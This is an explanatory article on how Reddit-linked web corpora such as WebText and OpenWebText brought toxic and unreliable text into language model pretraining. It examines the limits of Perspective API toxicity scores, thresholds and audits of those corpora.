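# Toxic text in Reddit-linked training data and its effect on language models

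## How links shared on Reddit became training text

A language model is a program that learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of writing. In 2019 the AI company OpenAI built such a collection from web pages that users of Reddit, a discussion site, had linked to and voted up. This kind of collection, called a Reddit-linked corpus, contains the linked pages but not the Reddit posts or the comments under them. OpenAI trained a model, GPT-2, on the pages, and other developers copied the method. Some of the pages contained hateful, abusive or unreliable text. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) found in *RealToxicityPrompts* that GPT-2 and several other models could produce toxic text (roughly, text rude or hostile enough to drive people out of a conversation) even when the opening words were harmless.

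These pages enter a model during pretraining, the long first stage of its education. The developer runs text through the model token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one) and adjusts the model's parameters so that it gives more probability to the token that actually came next. Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the GPT-2 paper, write the probability of a text x of n tokens as a product:

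p(x) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. The formula has no term for truth or decency. If an insult often follows a certain opening in the training pages, a model that predicts those pages well has to make the insult likely after that opening. GPT-2 learned to do a range of tasks through the same mechanism. Radford and colleagues wanted varied text because it would contain natural demonstrations of many tasks, and they printed examples from their corpus in which writers quoted a French phrase and then translated it.

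Reddit is divided into subreddits, communities that each have a topic. Users submit posts, many of which link to other sites, and other users vote the posts up or down. The resulting score is called karma. Reddit can quarantine a subreddit, which restricts access to it, or ban it, but neither step removes its links from the data that researchers use. Scrapers can easily reach quarantined subreddits, as Gehman and colleagues note, and bulk archives keep posts from banned ones.

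### Karma as a sign of quality

Radford and colleagues had trouble with the quality of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that was the obvious source of varied text. Earlier researchers had found many of its documents mostly unintelligible, and the OpenAI team saw similar problems in its own first experiments. Sifting a full crawl by hand would have been exceptionally expensive. Reddit's users had already done some sifting, so the team took every outbound link with at least 3 karma. They called the score a "heuristic indicator" that other users had found a link interesting, instructive or merely amusing.

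The rule produced 45 million links. The team extracted the text, removed duplicates and cleaned up the data, which left slightly over 8 million documents and 40 GB of text. They named this dataset WebText. They left out Wikipedia because many test sets draw on it.

Three karma is a low threshold. A post can reach it when a few more people like it than dislike it, even if none of them checked the linked page for accuracy or even opened it. Votes also depend on where the post appears, so a link to a racist article can pass the threshold in a racist subreddit. Gehman and colleagues further object that Reddit's users skew male, so selecting links by popularity tilts the corpus toward the language and views of some people over others.

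Selecting links by karma was probably a real improvement over using a crawl full of gibberish, but coherent, well-written text can still be hateful.

### Building OpenWebText

OpenAI did not release WebText. In OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the announcement of GPT-2, the company cited the danger of people generating deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale, and held back the dataset, the training code and the full model. It published a sample of the corpus that May. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University meanwhile built a public imitation, OpenWebText. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, and Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "openwebtext"*, on the site that distributes the corpus, describe the steps:

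1. Extract the links from Pushshift, an archive of Reddit posts, keep those whose posts had enough karma, and drop repeats. (Gokaslan and colleagues write "more than 3 up-votes"; Gehman and colleagues give the threshold as 3 or more.)
2. Discard links to videos, PDFs and other files unlikely to yield usable text, and discard Wikipedia.
3. Download the remaining pages and pull out their text with Newspaper, a software library for that purpose.
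4. Keep only the pages that an automatic language identifier classes as English.
5. Remove near-duplicates. A program represents each document as a set of short overlapping sequences, compares the sets, and removes documents whose similarity exceeds 0.5.
6. Remove documents shorter than 128 tokens, which tended to be less coherent.

The procedure left 8,013,769 documents, totaling 38 GB of text. No step involves checking pages for abuse or falsehood, or checking which subreddit a link came from.

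OpenAI used a blocklist to keep links from sexually explicit and otherwise offensive subreddits out of WebText. Radford and colleagues don't mention the blocklist in their description of the dataset. Gehman and colleagues found it in GPT-2's model card, a fact sheet in the model's code repository. But a page posted in a blocked subreddit could presumably still get in if someone also posted it in another subreddit.

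The two corpora also share less text than their shared method of construction would suggest. Gehman and colleagues searched for near-identical documents and found an overlap of about 29%, or at least 2.3 million documents. They used a strict test, counting two documents as a match only if their sets of five-character strings were at least 90% alike. OpenAI extracted text with partly different tools, so the share of web pages in common may be higher than the share of matching documents.

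Different collection periods may explain the rest of the mismatch, but sources disagree about the dates. Gehman and colleagues write that the two corpora drew on different but overlapping periods, while OpenWebText2's *WebText Background*, part of the documentation for a later corpus, gives December 2017 as the end date for both. If that is right, the mismatch must come mostly from cleaning rules and perhaps from pages that had disappeared before the Brown team tried to collect them.

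OpenAI disclosed almost nothing about those cleaning rules beyond the phrase "heuristic based cleaning". Gokaslan and colleagues tried several times to get details from the company and failed. They later worked out from the public sample that WebText documents ran from 40 to 1,024 tokens, while documents in their own OpenWebText had a minimum of 128 and no maximum. So an audit of OpenWebText, which anyone can inspect, is good evidence about the kind of text GPT-2 learned from, but it does not measure WebText itself.

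### Linked pages, comments and retrieved posts

People who say that a model was "trained on Reddit" may mean that it was trained on the pages Reddit users linked to, such as news stories and blog posts. These pages make up WebText and its successors.

People who refer to Reddit training data may mean the site's comments, used directly as training text. Comments sometimes leave visible traces in a model. In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison relayed that GPT-4 garbled the string "davidjl", which had its own entry in the model's vocabulary. The string probably came from a user named davidjl123, who had posted 163,477 times in a subreddit devoted to counting.

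Or they may mean retrieval, in which a chatbot searches the web while answering and reads a Reddit thread it finds. Retrieval does not alter the model's parameters, and a company can change how its chatbot searches within days. In August 2026 Willison reported measurements by Promptwatch, a firm that tracks chatbot answers, suggesting that ChatGPT's search had become much less likely to use Reddit. Such a change does not affect what the underlying model learned in pretraining. Similarly, an audit of WebText does not measure the tone of Reddit's comments.

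### From GPT-2 to the Pile

GPT-2 was trained only on WebText. Later models were trained on a mix of Reddit-linked pages and other sources. According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), the training data for RoBERTa, a 2019 model for analyzing text, added OpenWebText, news and stories to the books and Wikipedia articles used to train its predecessor, BERT. CTRL, also from 2019, was trained with a label for each source so that users could later request text in that source's style. Gehman and colleagues used the "Links" label to generate text in the style of OpenWebText.

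OpenAI extended WebText with links from January to October 2018, using the same karma rule. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) describes the resulting corpus, WebText2, which has 20.3 million documents and 96 GB of text. It is more than twice the size of WebText, a larger increase than one would expect from ten extra months of links.

OpenAI used a version of this corpus, WebText2, to train GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, lists about 499 billion tokens of available text, of which WebText2 supplied 19 billion, or just under 4%. OpenAI gave it 22% of the training mix because it considered the text higher in quality. During training, GPT-3 processed WebText2, including any bad text in it, 2.9 times on average, while it processed less than half of the filtered Common Crawl text at all.

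Reddit's votes also influenced the Common Crawl portion. OpenAI filtered the crawl by similarity to collections it considered good, and *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes the filter as a classifier trained on WebText, Wikipedia and books. A page that no Reddit user had shared was therefore more likely to be included if it resembled pages that Reddit users had shared. Processing reduced the crawl from 45 TB of compressed text to 570 GB, so the classifier's criteria had a considerable effect on what was kept and whose writing was excluded.

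OpenWebText2 is the public counterpart of WebText2 and one of the 22 sources in the Pile, an open training collection released in 2020. It covers Reddit posts from 2005 to April 2020 and includes languages other than English. Its builders changed the karma rule slightly by combining the scores of all posts that shared a link, as *Datasheet for the Pile* (2022) explains. The OpenWebText2 documentation gives the minimum combined score as 3, so a link that earned one point in each of three subreddits would qualify. The raw download contained 69.5 million documents, and 17.1 million remained after the builders applied the score threshold and removed near-duplicates.

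| Corpus | Reddit links covered | Documents | Text | Used in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebText | to December 2017 | just over 8 million | 40 GB | GPT-2 |
| OpenWebText | to December 2017, by one account | 8.0 million | 38 GB | RoBERTa, CTRL |
| WebText2 | to October 2018 | 20.3 million | 96 GB | GPT-3 |
| OpenWebText2 | 2005 to April 2020 | 17.1 million | 66 GB | the Pile, Megatron-Turing NLG |

*The Pile* (2021) also gives extra weight to its Reddit-linked part, OpenWebText2, counting it twice in each full pass so that it makes up 10% of the mix. The Pile's makers also filtered their web text with a classifier built on pages linked from Reddit, according to *AboutMe* (2024), a study of such filters. Developers who reused parts of the Pile could raise the weight again. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022), which describes a model with 530 billion parameters,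 gives OpenWebText2 19.3% of the training mix and 3.6 passes.

### Open datasets and licensing deals

Some later developers used signs of human approval other than Reddit links. Meta trained LLaMA, a model it released in 2023, on data from seven sources, none of them a Reddit-linked corpus. Its web filter favored pages resembling those that Wikipedia articles cite as references. *RedPajama* (2024) describes an open reconstruction of LLaMA's training data and notes that Meta did not give details of the classifier or name the web snapshots it used. The reconstruction's developers therefore had to guess. They extracted 38 million links from Wikipedia, downloaded 300,000 of the pages, trained a classifier on them, and set the cutoff so that the result matched LLaMA's data in size.

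In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) selected text by copyright status, assembling 8 TB that is in the public domain or under an open license. These examples show that developers have alternatives to Reddit links, but not that everyone has stopped using them. OpenWebText and the Pile were public, and anyone who trained on a copy was still using text selected through Reddit links. *The FineWeb Datasets* observes that technical reports on closed models only occasionally discuss pretraining data. When a report leaves the data out, outsiders cannot tell whether it included Reddit-linked pages.

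Reddit sells access to its own content, so its commercial agreements do not fill that gap. In January 2024 it signed contracts worth $203 million in total, with terms of two to three years, according to *Reddit Becomes AI Training Data Provider*, a summary by the investment research firm Sacra that takes the figures from Reddit's filing for its stock market listing. If the terms ran from signing, the earliest came up for renewal in January 2026 and the last will do so in January 2027. OpenAI has its own agreement, which gives it access to Reddit's data feed and brings Reddit content into ChatGPT.

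Reddit has tried to block those who collect its data without paying. In mid-2024 it told all web crawlers to stay off the site, apparently with an exception for Google. In August 2025 it said it would block the Internet Archive from most of the site after catching AI companies collecting Reddit data there, as Willison recorded at the time. Reddit has also sued. According to Hobbs and Lucas (2025), in *The Future Of Gen AI Training Amid Reddit Data Scraping Suit*, it accuses the defendants of harvesting its pages on an industrial scale through Google's search results, and points to its licenses with Google and OpenAI as the lawful way to get the data.

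A company with a license to Reddit's posts could use the links and votes to pick pages from the rest of the web, as OpenAI did in 2019. A license alone does not show whether any company does this.

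## How toxicity is scored, and what the score misses

A corpus of 8 million web pages is too large to check by hand, so most figures for toxicity in Reddit-linked corpora come from a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories. The usual choice has been Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched in 2017 to help publishers and platforms moderate comments. It gives each text a score from 0 to 1. It was free and fast, and researchers adopted it widely. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the API, 61 of which used it to evaluate language models.

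Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* counts a comment as toxic if it is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and would probably drive someone out of the conversation. The definition suits a comment thread better than a web page, which has no discussion to leave. It also depends on readers' reactions, which vary. Hartmann and colleagues cite research in which people spent less time on social media after toxic posts disappeared from their feeds. They also point out that Jigsaw's labelers could mark a comment as toxic if it was rude or if it seemed likely to drive people away, while the published definition requires both.

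### From raw output to probability

The version of Perspective that Gehman and colleagues used in 2020 was a neural network trained on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. Given one toxic and one harmless comment, it scored the toxic one higher about 97% of the time. But a network can rank texts well without an output of 0.7 meaning a 70% chance of toxicity, so Jigsaw calibrated the output with isotonic regression. This method sorts texts that people have already labeled by their raw output, then groups them into ranges so that the share labeled toxic never decreases as the output rises. A new text's score is the share labeled toxic in the range where its raw output falls.

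Gehman and colleagues concluded that they could read the score as the probability that a text is toxic. On that reading, a higher score means greater certainty that the text is toxic, not worse abuse. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) warn in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* that a text scoring 0.7 isn't necessarily more toxic than one scoring 0.5.

Even the probability reading is too generous, because a calibrated score holds only for the mix of texts behind the calibration. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw used a set that was half toxic and half non-toxic, and no real corpus looks like that. Bayes's rule gives the correction. Let s be the score and b the share of toxic texts in the collection under study. If the toxic and harmless texts otherwise resemble those in the calibration set, then

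P(toxic) = s × b / (s × b + (1 − s) × (1 − b))

A text that scores 0.7 has about a 21% chance of being toxic if it comes from a collection where 10% of texts are toxic, and less than a 5% chance if only 2% are.

In *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020) compared Perspective scores with human judgments of 1,000 tweets sent to candidates in the 2017 British general election. The tweets were spread evenly over the range of scores, and five trained annotators labeled each one. A score of about 0.7 matched a probability of only about 0.2 that the majority would call the tweet toxic, though the scores still ranked the tweets well. Refitting the scores to the annotators' labels reduced the average squared error on held-back tweets from 0.25 to 0.06. The researchers recommend that anyone who uses such a classifier refit its scores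 on a labeled sample of the texts being studied.

### What the threshold does

To count toxic texts, researchers need a cutoff score. Gehman and colleagues call a text toxic if it scores 0.5 or more, and later work on language models has mostly used the same cutoff. This counts a text scoring 0.51 the same as one scoring 0.99, and leaves out a text scoring 0.49.

With a half-and-half calibration set, a text that scores 0.5 is exactly as likely to be toxic as a text picked at random from the collection, because setting s = 0.5 in the formula above gives b. This is a much weaker cutoff than 0.5 would be if the score were a true probability, when any text above it would be more likely toxic than not.

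Other users set higher thresholds. Perspective's makers recommended 0.8 for moderation, according to Vidgen and colleagues, and a GitHub discussion about a similar classifier mentions 0.7 as the Perspective threshold for social scientists. The choice of threshold can change a result substantially when the counts are small. One candidate in the British data, Ivan Lewis, received ten tweets that scored above 0.7 but only two that scored above 0.8.

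### Checks against human readers

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman et al.) reports a test of Perspective in which three of the paper's authors judged 100 OpenWebText documents themselves. Their judgments agreed with the classifier 88% of the time, with a correlation of 0.83 (1 would be a perfect match). For 100 texts written by GPT-2, agreement was 80% and the correlation was 0.65. With samples this small, chance could explain the gap in agreement but is unlikely to explain the gap in correlation, so Perspective probably works less well on machine-written text. It is good enough to show that a model produces a lot of toxic text, but a poor basis for ranking two models whose scores are close.

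Welbl and colleagues suggest some reasons why Perspective's scores differ from human ratings. Perspective was trained on forum comments, which differ from language model output. The standard test also stops each output after 20 tokens, which may be too little text to judge. The cutoff can split a word, so that "assistant" becomes "ass" and triggers the classifier. Agreement with human raters tended to rise with longer outputs, although the raters often rejected high scores for models that had already been detoxified.

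Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of its input, or about 80 words, a limit that Hartmann and colleagues say the documentation did not mention. If an auditor submits a whole article at once, abuse in the tenth paragraph may not affect the score.

Human judgments are an inconsistent standard for toxicity. In the British study, one annotator labeled 12 of the 1,000 tweets toxic and another labeled 103. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, surveyed 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and the forum 4chan. LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a random comment toxic, and a single score doesn't show such differences.

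### Toxic text and fringe text

Toxicity is mainly a matter of tone. Hateful text attacks people for belonging to a group, such as a religion or an ethnicity, and it can do so politely. Profane text contains swearwords, which may be friendly. Fringe text promotes false or extremist claims in any tone. A page can be all of these at once, but the invented examples below show that these traits can also occur separately. The last column is a prediction based on Perspective's known errors, not a measurement.

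| Text | Example | Likely score |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic, not hateful | "Only an idiot would write this. Go away." | High |
| Hateful, polite | "Families of that faith are pleasant, but they should not own homes here." | Low |
| Conspiracy article | "Careful readers will notice that the ministry staged the outbreak to win the election." | Low |
| Extremist, calm | "Our movement regrets that armed struggle is now the responsible choice." | Fairly low |
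| Profane, friendly | "Damn, that was a good concert." | Raised |
| Quoted insult in a news report | "The mayor called her rival 'a pathetic idiot' and later apologized." | High |
| Harmless, names a minority | "My neighbor is a gay man who teaches chemistry." | Raised, at least in early versions |

Perspective has no attribute for truth, so its toxicity score cannot show how much propaganda or misinformation a corpus contains. It also returns separate scores for insults, profanity, threats and "identity attack", the closest attribute to hate speech, but most research on language models uses only the toxicity score. To identify fringe text, an auditor has to use other evidence, such as who published a page or where people shared it.

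Researchers tend to get poor results when they use the toxicity score to measure something related, such as incivility. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study of tweets by members of Congress in which no threshold made Perspective match human judgments of incivility well. The best F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and misses and has a maximum of 1, was 0.33. Hartmann and colleagues also report that Perspective routinely misses hate speech that relies on background knowledge rather than abusive words.

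Quotation causes the opposite error, in which non-toxic text is scored as toxic. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw's AI-powered toxic language detector is now processing 500 million requests daily* describes a test by researchers at Oxford and other institutions that included sentences quoting hate speech, or referring to it directly, to condemn it. Perspective classified only 15.6% to 18.4% of these sentences correctly. This matters for a corpus full of news stories, since reporters often quote abusive people.

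### Names of minorities and markers of dialect

Jigsaw found early on that its classifier gave high scores to harmless sentences that named a minority. Slides from Jigsaw, posted by the conference organizer Data Council, show that a naively trained model scored an announcement of a gay and lesbian film festival at 0.82 and a plain definition of the word "Muslim" at 0.46. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* explains that most of the training comments containing terms for race, religion or gender were labeled toxic, so the model learned to treat the terms themselves as signs of toxicity. Jigsaw disclosed the problem and ran a public competition to reduce it.

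Dialect has a similar effect. African American English is a group of varieties of English with its own grammar, spoken mostly by Black Americans. Gehman and colleagues used a word-based detector to estimate how likely each text was to be in this dialect. They split sentences from OpenWebText into an opening half (the prompt) and a closing half (the continuation). The toxicity score rose with the dialect estimate in prompts (r = 0.16), continuations (r = 0.21), and text that GPT-2 wrote without a prompt (r = 0.15).

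These correlations are weak, with the dialect estimate accounting for less than 5% of the variation in scores. They also can't separate a biased classifier from a real difference in toxicity among the texts in the sample. Bias is the more likely explanation, because several earlier studies had found that classifiers exaggerate the toxicity of writing in this dialect. If so, a filter built on the score could discard harmless text by the dialect's speakers. Outsiders can't trace the bias to its source because Jigsaw did not document who its labelers were, as Hartmann and colleagues complain.

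### Two measures of a model's output

A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to a harmless continuation one time and an abusive one the next. A test therefore has to sample each prompt repeatedly. To build the test set RealToxicityPrompts, which shares its name with their paper, Gehman and colleagues scored the sentences in OpenWebText, drew 25,000 from each quarter of the score range, and used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. The model being tested generates 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, and Perspective scores each continuation without the prompt.

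Write sᵢⱼ for the score of continuation j to prompt i, and N for the number of prompts. The two standard measures are:

- Expected maximum toxicity = (1/N) × Σᵢ maxⱼ sᵢⱼ, the average over prompts of the highest score among the continuations.
- Toxicity probability = the share of prompts for which maxⱼ sᵢⱼ ≥ 0.5, that is, for which at least one continuation is toxic.

A small case with three prompts and four continuations each shows the difference:

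| Prompt | Scores of the continuations | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.62 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.03, 0.08, 0.12, 0.30 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.10, 0.40, 0.45, 0.49 | 0.49 |

Expected maximum toxicity is (0.62 + 0.30 + 0.49) / 3 = 0.47. Toxicity probability is 1/3, because only prompt A has a continuation that scores 0.5 or higher. The toxic fraction, which some later benchmarks report as their main result, is about 8%, because only one of the twelve continuations is toxic.

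GPT-2's toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts was 0.48. This does not mean that nearly half of its continuations were toxic. Suppose every continuation had the same independent chance p of being toxic. The chance that all 25 are harmless is (1 − p)²⁵, so

1 − (1 − p)²⁵ = 0.48, which gives p = 1 − 0.52^(1/25) ≈ 0.026

If every prompt carried the same risk, a model would reach a toxicity probability of 0.48 with about 2.6% of its continuations toxic, or one in 39. But some prompts are riskier than others, so the average rate must be higher, because the measure counts each prompt once and extra toxic continuations to an already risky prompt add little. If half the prompts had a risk of 0.5% per continuation, the other half would need about 7.1% to reach the same 0.48, for an average of 3.8%. In the extreme case, 48% of prompts would always produce toxic text and the rest never would, for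 an average of 48%. We can't tell from toxicity probability alone where in this range a model lies.

Both measures also depend on how many continuations are sampled. If p is 2.6%, toxicity probability would be 0.12 after 5 continuations and 0.93 after 100, so figures based on different numbers of samples are not comparable. Repeated sampling also magnifies the classifier's mistakes. If Perspective wrongly flagged 1% of harmless continuations, independently, a model that never wrote anything toxic would still have a toxicity probability of 0.22 after 25 continuations.

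### When the classifier changes

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, with good reason, since slurs change and the early versions had known biases. But users could not keep using an old version, and the company said it could not announce every update.

In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023 with the classifier's newer version. The number of prompts rated toxic fell from 21,744 in 2020 to 11,676 (a 46% drop, though the paper gives 49%). Only 5,228 of the 25,000 full sentences that originally scored in the top quarter of the range still did. A model tested in 2023 could therefore look much less toxic than GPT-2 had in 2020 just because the classifier now tended to give the same text lower scores.

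Model rankings also changed when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored outputs of 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark from Stanford University that was then only about six months old. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd, where first is least toxic, even though its outputs were the same.

Rescoring only part of the data can make the problem worse. Many studies scored new continuations with the current version of the scoring tool but kept the 2020 labels for the prompts. Many of their "toxic" prompts would no longer have counted as toxic, which made models look safer than a consistent test would have. Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to publish their models' outputs with the date of scoring, and to rescore older outputs before comparing them with new ones.

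### After Perspective

That advice will be impossible to follow once Perspective closes. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets December 31, 2026 as the last day of service. The company stopped taking requests for access after February and offers no help with moving to another tool. It cites advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone product of this kind. Existing users can still obtain scores in early December 2026, but from January nobody will be able to score new text or recheck an old result. Hartmann and colleagues have saved scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, which later researchers can use as a fixed point of comparison.

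Detoxify, the most widely used open replacement for Perspective, avoids the problem of silent updates because anyone can download it and keep it unchanged. But it was trained on data that Jigsaw released for its public competitions, so it carries over Jigsaw's idea of toxicity, and its makers warn that it scores profanity as toxic whatever the writer's tone or intent. Some researchers use classifiers trained on ToxiGen, a dataset aimed at subtler hostility that simple filters miss. Others use OpenAI's moderation service, which is free but could change without notice, as Perspective did.

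Researchers can also use language models to score toxicity. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, two downloadable models for this purpose, take a written policy as input along with the text, so a researcher can specify what counts as a violation. Srikantha, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *TriEval*, used Anthropic's Claude Haiku to score outputs against a rubric. They rejected Perspective because it might change or go offline, but Haiku carries the same risk because it is also a commercial model behind an API. Haiku was also one of the four models being tested, so it scored its own outputs.

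A language model's toxicity judgments depend on its prompt as well as on the model itself, and a small change in the prompt's wording can shift the results. Hartmann and colleagues ask researchers who use a model as a judge to publish the prompt and settings. For new evaluations, they prefer human labels where possible, or downloadable classifiers that are calibrated and identified by version.

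## What the audits found in WebText and OpenWebText

Gehman and colleagues took their test prompts from OpenWebText, and in the same paper they examined the contents of both Reddit-linked corpora. They ran Perspective over at least 80 GB of text. OpenAI had not released WebText, but the team was able to score its documents. The corpus came without the URLs of its pages.

Perspective rated 2.1% of OpenWebText documents and 4.3% of WebText documents toxic at the usual cutoff of 0.5. Each corpus has about 8 million documents, so the shares come to roughly 170,000 and 340,000. The team applied the same cutoff to seven other Perspective attributes:

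| Attribute | OpenWebText | WebText |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| Severe toxicity | 1.4% | 4.1% |
| Profanity | 2.5% | 4.1% |
| Insult | 3.3% | 5.0% |
| Sexual content | 3.1% | 4.4% |
| Identity attack | 5.5% | 5.0% |
| Threat | 5.5% | 4.2% |
| Flirtation | 7.9% | 4.3% |

WebText has the higher share on the first five attributes and OpenWebText on the last three. One of those three is identity attack, the attribute closest to hate speech, so simply saying that WebText is twice as bad would be misleading. The attributes are also imprecise. OpenWebText has more than twice as many documents labeled threatening as labeled toxic, though a real threat would surely be toxic. News reports about violence may explain much of the difference.

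The WebText column is also odd because all eight shares fall between 4.1% and 5.0%, and almost as many documents are severely toxic as toxic. In OpenWebText, the severe share is only two-thirds of the toxic share. WebText may contain a block of pages, such as pornography, that score high on nearly every measure, or the scoring may have differed between the two corpora.

Most of the toxic documents in OpenWebText scored close to the cutoff. For a later experiment, Gehman and colleagues collected about 153,000 of the highest-scoring documents, roughly the top 2% of the corpus, leaving out any that had supplied test prompts. Their scores ranged from 0.497 to 0.991, with a mean of 0.591 and a standard deviation of 0.083, which means that at most about one in seven scored 0.8 or higher, the threshold that Perspective's makers recommended for moderation. If Perspective wrongly flagged just 1% of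 harmless documents, these errors would make up nearly half of the 170,000 documents flagged as toxic.

### Tracing the pages

OpenWebText stores the address of each page, which let the team investigate where its documents came from:

1. They extracted the name of the website from each address and looked it up in a set of reliability ratings for news outlets, which Baly and colleagues had published in 2018.
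2. They searched for the addresses in Pushshift's archive of Reddit posts to find the subreddits where people had posted each link.
3. They compared those subreddits with a list of banned and quarantined communities that Reddit users had put together.
4. For WebText, which has no addresses, they relied on the 2.3 million or more documents with a near-identical copy in OpenWebText, since each could take its address from the copy.

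The results below include the share that each count represents. Reddit writes the names of subreddits with "r/" in front.

| Documents | At least | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText, shared on a banned or quarantined subreddit | 212,000 | 8.0 million in the corpus | 2.6% |
| WebText, shared on a banned or quarantined subreddit | 63,000 | 2.3 million traceable | 2.7% |
| WebText, shared on r/The_Donald (quarantined) | 40,000 | 2.3 million traceable | 1.7% |
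| WebText, shared on r/WhiteRights (banned) | 4,000 | 2.3 million traceable | 0.2% |
| WebText, from news sites of low or mixed reliability | 272,000 | traceable documents with a rating, according to the paper | 12% |

Two of the paper's percentages don't quite match its counts. The first, "at least 3%", is either generously rounded or a share of a smaller total, perhaps the documents whose links turned up in the Reddit archive. The larger mismatch is in the last row, where 272,000 documents can be 12% only of a total of about 2.3 million, which is the whole traceable part of WebText, not just the documents with a rating. Many pages don't come from a rated news site, so the share among rated documents must be higher than 12%, possibly much higher.

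All these counts are lower bounds. About 5.7 million WebText documents had no match in OpenWebText and could not be traced this way. The archive of posts, the list of subreddits and the news ratings also had gaps. If the untraceable documents resembled the traceable ones, WebText would contain about 220,000 pages from banned or quarantined subreddits, but the traceable documents are not a random sample. They had to survive two different cleaning procedures and still be online when the Brown University team collected them.

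Gehman and colleagues also describe their toxicity estimates as lower bounds. That claim is harder to accept, because a classifier can overestimate the toxic share by flagging harmless text as well as underestimate it by missing toxic text.

### Unreliable news and toxic language

Less reliable news sites tended to have a larger share of toxic documents in OpenWebText. The relationship was moderate, with many exceptions. The rank correlation between reliability and toxic share was −0.35, where −1 would mean the toxic share always rose as reliability fell. Low-reliability sites also supplied fewer documents than more reliable ones.

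*Sub-Standards and Mal-Practices* (Hanley and Durumeric, 2023) found a similar pattern in Reddit comments. It studied 1.6 billion comments from January 2020 to June 2021, also using Perspective. Within the same subreddit, comments on articles from unreliable sites were on average 32% more likely to be toxic than comments on articles from reliable ones. This result describes readers' reactions, not the articles themselves. It may not hold on other platforms, since the paper cites one study of Twitter and another of YouTube that found no such difference between conversations around reliable and unreliable sources.

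A reliability rating also applies to a whole site, and the audit did not check individual pages for errors. Even sites with poor ratings publish some accurate stories, so an unknown number of the 272,000 documents from such sites contain false claims.

### What a banned subreddit says about a page

The subreddit counts need the same caution, because they include any page linked from a banned or quarantined subreddit, even if people also posted it in a dozen ordinary ones. The page may have earned its karma in a different subreddit. Members of political forums often link to mainstream newspapers, sometimes to complain about them, and nearly all of the most common sites in OpenWebText are news sites. So although GPT-2 was trained on 40,000 pages shared on r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, not all of them were propaganda.

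Gehman and colleagues found that documents shared on banned or quarantined subreddits were substantially more toxic than the rest, and that more of them scored 0.5 or higher on at least one Perspective attribute.

Even so, these subreddits probably account for only a small share of the toxic documents. If 10.5% of the documents shared there were toxic, five times the rate for OpenWebText as a whole, that would be about 22,000 documents, or 13% of the toxic total. The other 87% would have been shared in subreddits that Reddit had not acted against or that were missing from the list.

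The paper prints excerpts from two of these documents. The first, posted to r/The_Donald, scored 0.84. It accuses the left of tolerating misogyny against conservative women, and most of its abusive language consists of insults to Melania Trump that the writer appears to be quoting or parodying. The second, from r/WhiteRights, attacks the "anti White media" and scored only 0.61, although it is closer to what most people would call extremist.

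### Why the blocklist did not help

WebText's share of toxic text is twice that of OpenWebText, and its share of sexual content is also higher. This is surprising because OpenAI blocked links from sexually explicit and other offensive subreddits, while the Brown team apparently did not.

The provenance counts suggest that the blocklist did little to keep out pages from the subreddits on Gehman and colleagues' list. About 2.7% of the traceable WebText documents had been shared on a banned or quarantined subreddit, compared with 2.6% of OpenWebText. OpenAI may not have blocked those subreddits, since it collected links only up to December 2017 and Reddit banned or quarantined some communities later. Some of the pages may also have entered WebText through links on other subreddits.

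That could explain why WebText is no cleaner than OpenWebText, but not why it is more toxic. Document length may be part of the reason. OpenWebText's builders dropped documents shorter than 128 tokens, while the sample of WebText that OpenAI published includes some as short as 40. An insult makes up a larger share of a short document. Website owners or hosts may also have taken down some abusive pages before the Brown team tried to download them. Both explanations are guesses, and neither accounts for the three attributes on which OpenWebText does worse.

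### Comparisons that don't work

Judging whether Reddit's users picked out unusually toxic pages requires a comparison with other sources. Gehman and colleagues compare their figures with a study by Founta and colleagues (2018), in which 0.1% to 3% of online content was abusive or toxic, and conclude that the two corpora may simply reflect the normal rate of toxic content online. But that study measured tweets rather than web pages, and WebText's 4.3% is above its range.

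They also scored 100,000 random sentences from BookCorpus, a collection of about 7,000 books used to train GPT-1, and found that 9.1% were toxic. The examples they print are angry dialogue and a description of a rapist. The 9.1% can't be compared directly with the 2.1%, because it is a share of sentences rather than documents. If one sentence in 11 were toxic and these were scattered at random, a 30-sentence excerpt would have a 94% chance of containing at least one.

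Researchers have studied Common Crawl more often, but with different tools. One reason, according to *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024), is that Perspective's request limit is too low to score the archive's billions of documents, so the developers trained their own classifier to imitate it. *What's in the Box?* (2021) describes an audit that searched 5.8 million Common Crawl pages for hate speech and sexually explicit material, which are narrower categories than toxicity, and found both.

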